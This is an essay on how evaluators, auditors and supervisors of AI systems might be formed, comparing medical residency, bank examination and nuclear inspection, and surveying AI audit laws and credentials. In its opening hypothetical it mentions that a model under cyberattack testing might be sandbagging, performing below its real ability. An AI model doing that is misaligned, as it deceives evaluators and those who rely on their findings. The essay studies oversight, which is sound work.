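# Training the People Who Oversee AI: What Professional Formation Can and Cannot Supply

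## What AI overseers do and what professional formation means

AI oversight means judging an AI system, or the company that builds it, and acting on that judgment. An overseer may test a model before release, check whether a developer has done what it claims, or watch a system while a hospital or university uses it. Medicine, accounting, bank supervision and nuclear inspection have long prepared people for comparable work through apprenticeship, supervised practice and regular discussion of hard cases. Educators call this slow process formation. AI oversight is a much younger occupation, and there is no agreement yet on how to prepare people for it.

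The difficulty shows in decisions like this one. An evaluator (a person who designs, runs and interprets tests of an AI system) has had three weeks to find out whether a new model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The model failed most of the tasks, but in four runs it got most of the way to a working attack and then stopped, for no reason the evaluator can see in the transcript. The developer's engineers say the test software cut the model off whenever a tool responded too slowly, and that their own longer runs produced no working attack. This is plausible. The release is in two days, and the developer would like the findings tomorrow.

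The terms of this imaginary case are ordinary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of audit for leading AI companies. In the lightest, which typically lasts a few weeks, auditors access the model through its programming interface and must largely take the company's statements at face value.

Skepticism means withholding acceptance of a claim until there is sufficient evidence for it, and looking for evidence against it. Here, the evaluator can check the engineers' explanation. If they are right, the logs should contain a slow tool call at the point where each of the four runs ended, and the same tasks should end in ordinary failure when given a longer time limit. If one run stopped with no slow call near it, the explanation accounts for only the other three. An evaluator who disbelieved the engineers without checking would be no more skeptical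 in this sense than one who trusted them without checking, and would learn about as little.

Suppose the evaluator has time to rerun only two of the four tasks, and both reruns fail in the ordinary way. The evaluator now needs judgment, which means reaching sound conclusions in particular cases that no rule settles. The evaluator must decide whether two reruns are enough, whether the model might be performing below its real ability (evaluators call this sandbagging), and whether to ask for a delay that would cost the developer money and might be needless.

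The evaluator then has to write the summary, and could truthfully report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably assist with new kinds of attack. Brundage and colleagues give nearly that sentence as an example of what a light audit can conclude, and they say such an audit cannot detect abilities that take sophisticated methods to bring out. A hospital's security staff, reading the sentence after release, would not know about the four runs. Ethical sensitivity is noticing that a situation raises a moral question and seeing whom it affects. An evaluator can easily lack it here, because choosing the wording feels like editing. Deadlines also make the moral question easier to miss. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' own safety teams to sign off early to meet launch dates, and an outside evaluator, though free of the company's chain of command,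 works toward the same date.

### Three kinds of overseer

Evaluators are one kind of overseer. An auditor checks a developer's or user's claims and practices against a stated standard and gives an independent conclusion. Other overseers supervise systems in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines that work as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it.

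| | Evaluator | Auditor | Person supervising a system in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out what a system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold | Check claims and practices against a standard | Catch bad outputs and failures, and step in |
| Main evidence | Test runs and transcripts, sometimes logs and model internals | Documents, decision records, interviews, repeats of the company's own tests | Single outputs, alerts, error trends |
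| Time | Often a few weeks before a release | Weeks to months, years for the deepest audits | Seconds or minutes for a case, days or weeks for a trend |
| Power to act | Report, qualify, advise delay | Give, qualify or withhold a conclusion that others rely on | Override an output or halt the system, if the employer allows it |

The columns describe roles, and one organization can fill more than one of them. In September 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, published a summary of its own prerelease evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Over the next two months, it published reviews of two sections of a risk report that Anthropic had written about itself, which is closer to an auditor's task.

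In a few weeks of reading what the company hands over, an auditor can find glaring gaps between a policy and the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues' next level takes months and costs, by their loose estimate, $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for the lightest. In that time the auditor can also find gaps between policy and practice by repeating a sample of the company's tests, reading its release checklists and asking staff how they actually made a decision. At either level, an auditor can be right about the flagship product and wrong about the company, because a riskier internal model was outside the scope or because engineers gave the product a new tool the week after the audit. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. Deciding which part of a company can stand for the whole takes the same sort of judgment as the evaluator's two reruns. More people may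 soon have to exercise that judgment, since US lawmakers are proposing third-party auditors for advanced models, as Whitford reported in *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (2026).

People who supervise systems in use tend to have less time and more direct power. In Gaube and colleagues' example, an AI tool marks suspected bleeding on a head scan. A radiologist can override it for the patient at hand, a clinical safety officer watches for falling accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can require the vendor to retrain it. The time can be very short. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had graded, which comes to under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every one,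 and found this ineffective and frustrating. (These were four small design workshops, and they show how the work felt better than how well people did it.)

Faas and colleagues adopt four conditions for effective human oversight of a system from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a risk, control over their own conduct (which an exhausted person lacks), and the intention to do the job properly. Preparation can plausibly supply much of the knowledge and some of the intention, but not the power. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". Outside evaluators can face a similar problem, because developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on confidential information.

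### Formation, training and certification

Training teaches a skill, such as running a standard set of cyber tests and tabulating the scores. Certification attests that someone has met a defined standard, often on the day of an exam. Formation is the long process by which a novice acquires a profession's knowledge, skill, habits of judgment and sense of duty. A trained and certified evaluator would know how to rerun the four odd tasks. But a short course does not obviously teach the habits of reading transcripts closely enough to notice that the tasks are odd and still caring about them two days before a release.

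Lawyers can be certified with little testing of their professional formation. Judith Welch Wegner, who helped write a major study of American law schools, argued in *The Carnegie Foundation's Educating Lawyers* (The Bar Examiner, 2011) that bar exams largely test whether graduates can reason like lawyers. Some states add an exercise with a realistic case file, but she thought that was mostly analytical too. She had some sympathy for the examiners, who struggle to measure anything else reliably and can hardly test what schools do not teach. In medicine, *A Summary of Educating Physicians*, by Cooke, Irby and O'Brien, treats competence as a minimum for every physician and calls for the development of professional values, actions and aspirations to be the "backbone" of the whole education.

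Both works came out of a decade of research at the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching on how American schools prepare clergy, lawyers, engineers, nurses and physicians. *Formation of Professionalism and Purpose* (Colby and Sullivan, 2008) describes three "apprenticeships" common to all five professions. The word is a metaphor for parts of an education that happen at the same time, mostly inside a school.

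The apprenticeship of knowledge covers the academic base and the profession's way of reasoning, such as biological science for a medical student or legal doctrine and analysis for a law student. The apprenticeship of practice covers the craft, which medical students learn in supervised clinical work and simulations, and law students learn in legal clinics and in courses on skills such as interviewing and negotiation. The apprenticeship of identity and ethics brings students into the standards and purposes of the profession, until those seem part of doing the job. Colby and Sullivan found this third apprenticeship almost always weaker than the other two. They name "habits of interpretation or salience" among the qualities it ought to produce. A person with these habits sees a complicated situation partly in moral terms from the start. This is very close to ethical sensitivity, and the evaluator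 needs it to see the wording of the summary as more than editing.

The scheme mostly carries over to AI oversight. Knowledge would include how models work and the statistics of testing, and practice would include designing a test or interviewing a developer's staff. Identity is harder to adapt. A physician's first duty is to the patient in the room, but an evaluator typically works by arrangement with the company under examination, on behalf of people the evaluator will never meet. An apprenticeship of identity for evaluators would first have to settle whom they serve.

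For the Carnegie medical study, researchers visited 11 of the 130 accredited US schools, chosen partly for interesting innovations, and carried out about 184 interviews and 100 observations. This is good evidence of how schools teach, but weak evidence that a stronger apprenticeship of identity makes graduates behave better, because the researchers did not follow graduates into their careers. *The Law School Laboratory*, an article from a decade after the Carnegie report on law, describes this apprenticeship as still neglected and calls for experiments on it.

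### Signature pedagogies

Shulman (2005), in *Signature pedagogies in the professions*, introduced the term "signature pedagogy" for the characteristic form of teaching that nearly every school in a profession uses. In a first-year law class on contracts, the professor questions one student at a time about a court case, follows each answer with another question, and keeps directing the student back to the exact words of the text. In medicine, the equivalent is the clinical round, in which a senior physician or a resident (a physician still in specialist training) leads a group of novices through the day's patients. For each patient, they go through the presentation of the case, pointed questions, other possible interpretations, a working diagnosis and a treatment plan.

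Such routines teach attitudes along with their subject. Shulman gives an example from law school, where Carnegie's observers saw students ask whether a ruling was fair as well as legally correct. The instructors generally replied that the students were there to learn the law, and that fairness was a separate question. A student who hears this all year may well learn to stop asking. Something similar could happen in AI evaluation if seniors reviewed a novice's statistics every week but never asked who would rely on the result.

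AI evaluators have had little time to develop a routine of this kind. Law's case method goes back to Harvard in the 1870s, while METR announced only in December 2023 that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit.

### Apprenticeship, supervised practice and the case conference

An apprenticeship in the literal sense is a long working relationship. The novice joins people who do the job, watches them, takes over small pieces of real work, and gets larger ones as the seniors begin to trust the results. Much of what the novice learns isn't in any manual, such as which anomalies experienced people investigate or let go, and how they deal with an irritated developer.

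In supervised practice, a novice does real work under a senior who observes, corrects and gradually withdraws. A new evaluator might begin by reading the same transcripts as a senior colleague and comparing notes. Some months later, the novice might draft the findings while the senior looks only at the doubtful runs. Wegner, in The Bar Examiner, describes the same gradual withdrawal in good law teaching, where the instructor gets students to think aloud, coaches them to the next level and steps back once they can manage alone. This supervision takes seniors' time. Cooke and colleagues found that clinical teachers had less and less time to teach and had left much of the work to residents.

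A case conference is a regular meeting at which practitioners examine a real case, often one that went wrong. Typically, someone who worked on the case presents the facts in the order they arrived and pauses at the point of decision, without revealing the outcome. Colleagues say what they would have done and why. The presenter then tells them what happened, and the group works out which signs were visible at the time and whether to change a procedure. A team of evaluators could review the four stopped runs this way six months after the release, if someone had by then found out what the model could really do.

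### Four views of how to prepare overseers

People who agree that overseers need judgment, skepticism and ethical sensitivity can still disagree about how to get those qualities. Some would train overseers through supervised practice, arguing that judgment develops mainly through work on real cases under a senior colleague. Others want an examining body to certify overseers, so that outsiders can tell who has met a common standard. Others would score overseers on test cases with known answers, arguing that without a score nobody can tell good judgment from confidence. Still others would change institutions and tools first, since even a well-prepared person can do little without time, access and authority.

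A country or a company could combine these approaches. A trainee could work under supervision, practice on scored cases and sit an examination at the end, inside an organization that had first secured proper access to developers. The views disagree about what to prioritize, because there are few experienced evaluators and they have to divide their time between sitting with novices, writing examination questions, building cases with known answers and negotiating for developers' logs.

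## The case for forming overseers through supervised practice

Supporters of supervised practice want experienced evaluators to spend most of their teaching time working beside novices. This is expensive because each evaluator can work with only a few novices at once, while hundreds could read a good manual. The case for it depends on how much of what experienced evaluators know could be written in a manual.

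Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought experts could never write down everything they know, and he called the part they leave out tacit knowledge. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he described a medical student at a course on chest X-rays. The radiologist comments on the lungs, and the student, who can see only the heart, the ribs and some blotches between them, suspects the experts are imagining things. After a few weeks of listening and looking at new films, the student begins to see the lungs, and later the scars and signs of disease in them. The student had heard the right words from the first day, but could make sense of them only after hearing them many times while looking at real films.

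Reading the transcripts of a model's test runs may be similar. A manual can tell novices to look for runs that stop early. An experienced evaluator may also feel that a model gave up too easily on a step it had managed an hour before, without being able to say exactly what "too easily" means. The comparison is imperfect because lungs look much the same from one decade to the next, while AI models change enough that an evaluator's skill could be out of date within a year.

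Donald Schön studied how professionals think when they first have to work out what the problem is. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), an architecture student is stuck because her design for a school will not fit the slope of the site. Her teacher draws over her sketches, talking through his thinking as he tries a layout, looks at how it affects the rest of the building, and revises it. The four stopped runs in the imaginary cyberattack evaluation also require someone to work out what the problem is. A novice could get the possible causes from a checklist, but would learn more about choosing between them from a senior colleague who thinks aloud while deciding which to check first.

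Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's *Situated Learning* (1991) draws on studies of apprentices in several trades. Apprentice tailors in Liberia began with finishing work such as buttons and hems, then sewed the pieces together, and learned to cut cloth last. By then they had handled many garments and knew what the cut had to achieve, and their early mistakes had ruined very little cloth. Lave and Wenger call this "legitimate peripheral participation", which means doing real but minor work in a trade, where mistakes do little damage. The book also describes some US supermarkets that put apprentice butchers at a wrapping machine, out of sight of the experienced butchers who were cutting the meat. These apprentices did real work but learned little of the trade. An AI evaluation team that kept its novices busy formatting tables of results could likewise expect them to learn little about evaluation.

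Another question is what people do under pressure. Medical educators often use George Miller's 1990 pyramid, which rises from knowing, through knowing how and showing how, to doing. In 2016, Richard Cruess, Sylvia Cruess and Yvonne Steinert proposed adding a new top level, "is". They pointed out that someone may behave professionally only while an assessor is watching, and argued that conduct is more dependable once the profession's values are part of the person's identity. This matters for an evaluator two days before a release, when nobody will check whether they read the last 30 transcripts. But an evaluator who spends every day with a developer's engineers may come to identify with them instead of with other overseers.

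These works explain how supervised practice could produce judgment, and outcome studies of residency are a better guide to how well it does so.

### Medical residency, step by step

In the United States, residency takes three years for general internal medicine and seven for neurosurgery. A resident might, for example, be learning to admit patients through the emergency department.

At first, the resident watches a senior physician admit a patient. The resident sees what good work looks like and, if the senior talks while working, learns which details make an experienced physician slow down. The resident then admits a patient with the senior in the room, which hospitals call direct supervision. The senior can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, and the resident learns which parts of the job are harder than they looked.

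Under indirect supervision, the senior is elsewhere but can come if needed. The resident has to decide when to call, which means judging their own limits. Nobody can practice this with a senior beside them. At a later stage, the senior reviews the case only afterward, and the resident learns to make a decision and live with it overnight. Most residents also end up supervising newer ones, and have to work out the reasons for choices they now make automatically. Educators call this progression graded responsibility.

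How much independence medical trainees had used to depend heavily on their year of training. In 2005, the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed tying it to "entrustable professional activities". These are defined tasks, such as handing a patient over to the next shift, that a supervisor can decide to let a trainee do alone. On the usual five-level scale, a trainee may observe, act with a supervisor present, act with a supervisor on call, act alone, or supervise others. The same resident can be trusted to hand over patients alone but still need a supervisor present when inserting a chest tube.

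Tara Kennedy and colleagues found in 2008 that supervising physicians considered more than skill when deciding whether a trainee could work independently. The physicians also considered whether trainees knew their limits, told the truth about what they had and hadn't done, and were conscientious. An examiner who meets a candidate for one afternoon has little chance to observe these qualities. They matter just as much in AI evaluation, where a lead who signs a report relies on a junior colleague to admit having skimmed half the transcripts. But supervisors can also trust people who are merely confident or likable, and a short-staffed team may trust a trainee because someone has to do the work.

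### Bank examiners

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors resemble AI overseers more than physicians do. They judge companies that would usually prefer a favorable report, and they do much of their work inside those companies.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States and has long kept resident teams at the largest ones. It hires many of its examiners as beginners. In 2008, the OCC asked applicants for either a degree in accounting, finance or a related subject, or three years of relevant work. One examiner profiled on the OCC's careers site served 16 years in the Army and applied after an examiner spoke to one of his college classes.

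One trainee bank examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) joined a training team of four trainees and two leaders. According to the OCC's 2013 description of the job, trainees spent six to eight months on such a team and took part in real examinations from the start. Under close supervision, they checked compliance with the law, analyzed data, discussed findings with the bank's management and drafted comments. They usually traveled from Monday to Friday. The travel rotates trainees among banks, which probably helps their judgment, because someone who has seen only one bank's loan files cannot tell which of its habits are unusual. In 2004, new OCC examiners also had a sponsor, an experienced colleague who helped plan their first year.

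After the training team, OCC trainees continue with coursework, assignments on the job and a training plan that they draw up with their managers. They then take the Uniform Commission Exam, which the agency runs. The OCC's *Bank Examiner Careers*, a page from 2004, described the exam as a test of whether someone has the knowledge and skills to lead a bank examination. Those who pass are commissioned as National Bank Examiners and can manage an entire examination. The agency says the process takes "several years". Bank supervisors evidently see no conflict between formation and testing, but they set the exam after years of supervised work and use it to decide who may lead.

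### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors permanently at US nuclear plants since 1978. Each operating plant has at least two. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* reported in 2022 that some inspectors came from the Navy's nuclear program, some from industry and some straight from college. They visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and talk to employees who have safety concerns.

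In June 2025, the NRC added a route to qualification for resident inspectors that resembles medical residency more closely than the older route does. *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025) divides the new route into three phases. In the Fundamental phase, trainees prepare to work at a reactor site. In the Basic phase, they learn routine duties at a site under direct supervision. Their branch chief or a deputy then watches them work and decides whether they are ready for a site of their own. In the third phase, those judged ready become apprentices, doing the daily work independently while the senior resident teaches them the harder parts.

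The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025) lists what resident inspectors must be able to do. Only four courses are compulsory. For everything else, trainees practice with a mentor until they think they can manage alone, and then ask for an assessment. The mentor watches, records "met standards" or "not ready yet" for each requirement, and writes down why.

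Much of the list consists of routine tasks that require skepticism. Apprentices check that the plant's risk software correctly shows which equipment is available. After raising a concern, they check whether staff recorded it accurately in the plant's own records. They learn to calm a heated conversation with plant staff, and to recognize wrongdoing by those staff and misconduct by NRC colleagues. An AI evaluator could adopt the records check almost unchanged, by checking how a developer's own documents summarized the evaluator's findings.

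At the end, candidates face a practical board of at least three assessors for two or three hours. They receive some of the scenarios 30 to 45 days ahead, investigate them and present their conclusions. The assessors then change details and ask how the conclusions would change, which makes a memorized answer much less useful. Candidates also respond to a simulated emergency, take a complaint from a worried employee and discuss an ethical dilemma. The assessors each record a verdict before conferring, and the candidate's own supervisor cannot chair the board. The older route, which most other reactor inspectors still follow, ends with an oral board of about two hours. It also focuses on what the inspector would do in a given situation, and the NRC tells board members to limit technical questions and avoid testing recall. The rules allow 24 months for qualification.

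Requalification is looser. Residents take refresher training on their type of reactor every three years, and an inspector who misses required refreshers can lose the right to inspect independently. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Qualification Programs* (2025) found that the agency tracked refresher training informally and that many staff relied on personal reminders. It also cited a 2023 inquiry into one region, where residents had inspected spent-fuel storage without the proper qualification. So a carefully designed program does not guarantee that the inspectors at a site have completed it.

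The NRC also tries to keep residents from growing too close to the plant's staff, and discourages them from joining social activities with plant employees. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" toward the company, so an inspector who distrusts everything the plant's staff say would not meet the standard either. Managers observe each inspector at work at least once a year where practicable, and residents spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Since 2025, a resident may stay at one plant for up to ten years. Residents who leave a plant must normally spend at least four years in other assignments before returning.

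The previous limit was seven years. Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2025), a memo by the Commission's secretary, attributes the change to difficulty filling resident posts. Hanson (2025), in *Recommendation to Increase Resident Inspector Tour Length*, explained that the shorter limit forced residents to move house. Safford also asks staff to assess later how the change affects recruitment and retention, but not how three more years at one plant affect objectivity, which the limit was meant to protect.

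The NRC (1997) was weighing objectivity against continuity of experience when resident inspectors' average experience had fallen and more were leaving each year. Keeping the same assessor at an AI company for years would raise the same problem, perhaps sooner, since many evaluators could go on to work for the developer.

### How far AI evaluation resembles these jobs

Nuclear inspection rules have been fairly stable. The current system of reactor oversight began in April 2000, and Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) calls this year's changes, which cut resources for safety inspections by about 38%, the most substantial since then. Even so, a mentor who qualified 15 years ago learned largely the same system that today's trainees are learning. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues point out that standards for outside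 assessment of AI are at an early stage and that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Senior AI evaluators therefore have fewer settled methods to teach, but they can still pass on habits, such as rerunning a test before believing an explanation, that should last longer than any particular test.

What a novice can learn depends on what they are allowed to see. *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the nuclear industry's trade body, NEI, describes resident inspectors as having "unfettered access" to plants, and federal regulations require operators to give it. Residents attend the plant's daily meetings. They and visiting inspectors also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, on weekends or on holidays, and under the NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) they are to avoid a predictable schedule. Trainees see hundreds of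 ordinary days, so they learn what an unusual one looks like. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators of AI work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. A novice who sees only the finished model and the company's explanations is much like the butcher's apprentice at the wrapping machine. The assessors whom a few AI developers now embed see more, but their access depends on the developer's agreement.

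An overseer's legal powers affect what trainees learn. A bank examiner can question a bank's officers under oath, and the agencies that employ examiners and inspectors can issue binding orders and fines. Trainees in both jobs can watch a senior press unwelcome questions on a company that can't end the relationship. A private evaluator whose contract is up for renewal may press less hard, and a novice who watches would learn that this is how evaluators behave. This seems the most serious difficulty in applying the model to AI, because supervised practice passes on whatever seniors do, including the compromises they make to keep their access.

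Supervised practice also depends on having enough senior staff. The OCC's training team had one leader for every two trainees. The NRC tells regional managers to provide enough mentors and to release them from part of their inspection work, but it has trouble filling resident posts. Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, which was an improvement. The agency also missed its target for giving residents experience at other sites, which Aird attributes to the government shutdown late that year.

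AI evaluation starts with far fewer experienced people. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* recounts how nuclear inspection expanded quickly, from 20 resident inspectors in 1978 to residents at every operating plant by 1981. But the government had been trying out resident inspectors since 1974 and could draw on other inspectors it already had. AI organizations could similarly borrow senior staff from cybersecurity testing or financial auditing, who know how to question a company's account of itself. These senior staff would have to learn about models alongside their trainees.

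### The objection that professions restrict entry

Economists have distrusted long apprenticeships since Adam Smith, who argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that they were unnecessary even for watchmaking and mainly protected masters from competition. Milton Friedman made a similar charge against American medicine in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). If the members of a profession decide how long training lasts and how many people may begin it, they can keep their numbers low and their fees high while sincerely believing that they are protecting quality.

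A handful of organizations employ many of the experienced AI evaluators, so a rule that every evaluator must train for three years under one of these people would give those organizations control over entry to the field. It might also keep out security researchers who have no degree but are unusually good at breaking models. Slow qualification can also leave public agencies short of qualified staff. In 2021, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General found that the agency had worryingly few qualified inspectors for the control of nuclear material. Their training could take more than two years, and the agency had no plan for qualifying people faster in an emergency.

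Much of this objection concerns fixed terms and narrow entry requirements, which supervised practice doesn't need. When the NRC's commissioners raised the limit on time at one site to ten years, they also opened resident posts to physical scientists and people with equivalent experience, and kept the training and qualification program as it was. The new route for residents sets no fixed amount of preparation for each task, so people who can already do the work can demonstrate that and move on. But trainees still need a mentor's time, and whoever allocates that time still controls who gets in.

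The other half of the objection is that apprentices inherit their masters' mistakes. William Halsted, who set up the first American surgical residency at Johns Hopkins in the late 19th century, also promoted the radical mastectomy, an operation for breast cancer that removed the chest muscles along with the breast. His trainees taught it to their own trainees, and it remained standard for most of a century. Randomized trials that Bernard Fisher and others began in the 1970s found that women lived just as long after less extensive surgery. Graded responsibility under devoted teachers had made surgeons skilled at an operation that most of their patients didn't need.

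Polanyi accepted that learning by example means submitting to authority, since an apprentice has to trust the master's way of working before they can judge it. If a senior evaluator can't explain why some anomalies are safe to ignore, a novice can't easily find out that the senior is wrong. The NRC's independent verdicts and visits to other plants offer some protection against one lenient mentor or one plant's bad habits, but they would be much less likely to catch an error that all the assessors had learned from the same teachers. Surgeons found their own shared errors by following patients for years and counting how many survived. Evaluators would need a comparable record of what models did after seniors had judged them safe.

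## The case for certifying competence by examination

An examination puts a profession's standard in writing, where outsiders can read it and object. If senior evaluators included a mistaken belief in a published syllabus, a security researcher who had never met them could point it out.

Examinations are also quick to set up. A professional association can write a syllabus and a bank of questions in a year or two, then test thousands of people without taking up senior colleagues' time. Someone who is good at breaking models but has no degree or contacts in the field could study at home and take the same exam as everyone else. That could widen the small, closely connected group of evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that qualified evaluators overlap heavily with developers'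 staff and contractors, and repeats a warning that the two groups' shared networks and ideas about AI risk could produce a "monoculture".

A common examination also lets strangers compare candidates. A hospital choosing between two auditors can compare their exam results, but it can't easily tell which had the more demanding mentor. Someone marking an anonymous paper cannot be swayed by a candidate's confidence or charm. Lawmakers can also name a certificate in a statute, which is hard to do with a mentor's endorsement.

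Lawmakers have begun to demand competent AI auditors and overseers, but they have mostly left competence undefined.

### What the laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest. It covers companies that train the largest models and, with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, each company must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has published a safety framework and follows it. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the comparable laws in California and New York do not require independent audits.

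Illinois requires auditors of AI developers to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of AI models. The audit provision names no examination or credential, and the developer picks the auditor. A firm with two former safety researchers and ten generalists might well qualify, even if the researchers never looked at the developer's evidence. The auditor's report must at least list everyone who worked on it, and a lead auditor must sign it. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in CPA Practice Advisor, criticizes the statute for leaving that question unanswered.

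In the chapter where he attacked medical licensing, Milton Friedman distinguished three arrangements that lawmakers have tried. Under registration, practitioners only have to put their names on an official list. Certification adds a public statement that someone has a skill, but customers may still hire uncertified people. Licensing bars anyone without a license from doing the work. Friedman thought certification could give customers the information they needed without barring anyone from the trade.

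California will require AI auditors to register, but not to pass an examination. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit, even a voluntary one, without registering. Auditors must list any relevant certifications they hold, and a team must "collectively" have the knowledge and skills for the job. The state agency that runs the registry may add standards of competence later.

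AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on competence and independence if they follow their profession's standards. A California accountant's license requires an examination and at least a year of supervised experience, but neither has to involve AI. Lawmakers evidently found it easier to rely on an established credential from a related field than to define competence in AI oversight.

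A second California law, SB 813, comes closer to certification, but it covers organizations rather than individuals. By January 1, 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which assess AI systems or developers. The agency must consider whether each applicant employs or engages people with "sufficient technical expertise". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any company to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to a recognized standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

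Connecticut is experimenting on a smaller scale, with a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). The provision takes effect on October 1, 2027, and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031. Applicants must describe their staff's qualifications, the risks they will check for, and the level of each risk they consider acceptable.

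Congress is considering full licensing of IVOs. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new official in the Commerce Department would license them after reviewing their methods and their assessors' technical qualifications. An IVO could lose its license if models it had verified fell short of the bill's standard for reducing catastrophic risk, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it adequately. That would judge assessors by results instead of certificates, although catastrophes are too rare to give much early warning of a bad assessor. A separate provision would require annual compliance audits, and its wording on competence is almost identical to Illinois's. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill, introduced in July 2026, is still in committee.

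The EU AI Act also covers people who supervise systems in use. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to design them so that a person can understand their limits, notice anomalies, override an output and stop the system. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". For most systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometrics, two such people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

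Neither article mentions an examination. Both were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to AI built into regulated products. Amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

Under all these provisions, somebody must decide whether a particular person or firm is competent. In Illinois, the developer decides first, and it has little reason to be strict. A respected examination would make it harder for the developer to choose a weak auditor and would give the state's attorney general something simple to check. Several organizations already sell credentials that might serve this purpose.

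### The credentials that exist

ISACA, an association best known for certifying auditors of computer systems, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) certification in 2025 and has since added Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR). The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification. Several training companies, including PECB, certify lead auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI work.

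| Credential | Who can take it | Subjects | Examination | Supervised AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAIA | Holders of ISACA's main audit credential or certain accounting and internal-audit qualifications | AI governance and risk, AI operations, audit tools and techniques | 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours | None |
| AAIR | Holders of an existing credential in risk or a related field | Governing AI risk, risks over a system's life cycle, running a risk program | Multiple choice | None |
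| AIGP | Anyone | Basics of AI governance, laws and standards, governing development, governing use | 100 multiple-choice questions in just under three hours | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor (PECB) | Usually people who have just taken a five-day course | The standard's requirements, and how to plan, run and close an audit | Three-hour written examination | None, but the full title requires 300 hours of audit work |

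The AAIA is the best fit for auditors. Almost half its questions concern operations, such as managing data, controlling changes to a system and responding to incidents, and about a fifth concern audit techniques. Someone who passes should know to ask for a developer's release checklist and to test a sample of decisions against it. Most candidates will also have years of ordinary auditing experience, because ISACA's main audit credential requires five years of relevant experience, some of which study can replace. That work may have taught them a lot about questioning what a company says about itself.

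PECB's scheme separates passing the examination from being able to do the job. A candidate who passes but has no experience becomes only a "provisional auditor". The full title requires five years of work experience in addition to the 300 hours. This division is sensible, but the job is to audit management systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks whether a company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and reviewed its own performance. A company could do all this well and still release a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks.

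The four credentials are for auditors and managers. None requires candidates to test a model or read its transcripts, so an evaluator could hold all four without having run an evaluation.

Standard-setters with long experience of certifying companies require more than a one-time test of auditors. ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which covers organizations that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The general standard requires a certification body to set criteria for its auditors' competence and check each auditor against them. The body may use examinations, interviews, work records or colleagues' feedback for this check, but it must also periodically observe each auditor at work on site.

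The UK government considered certifying the people who do this work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in Britain's market for AI assurance, which includes auditing and testing. It weighed certifying individuals, certifying their methods and accrediting firms, and concluded that individuals were the best place to start because standards for the other two were too immature. The department planned to bring together professional bodies and others to write a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support a certification or registration scheme.

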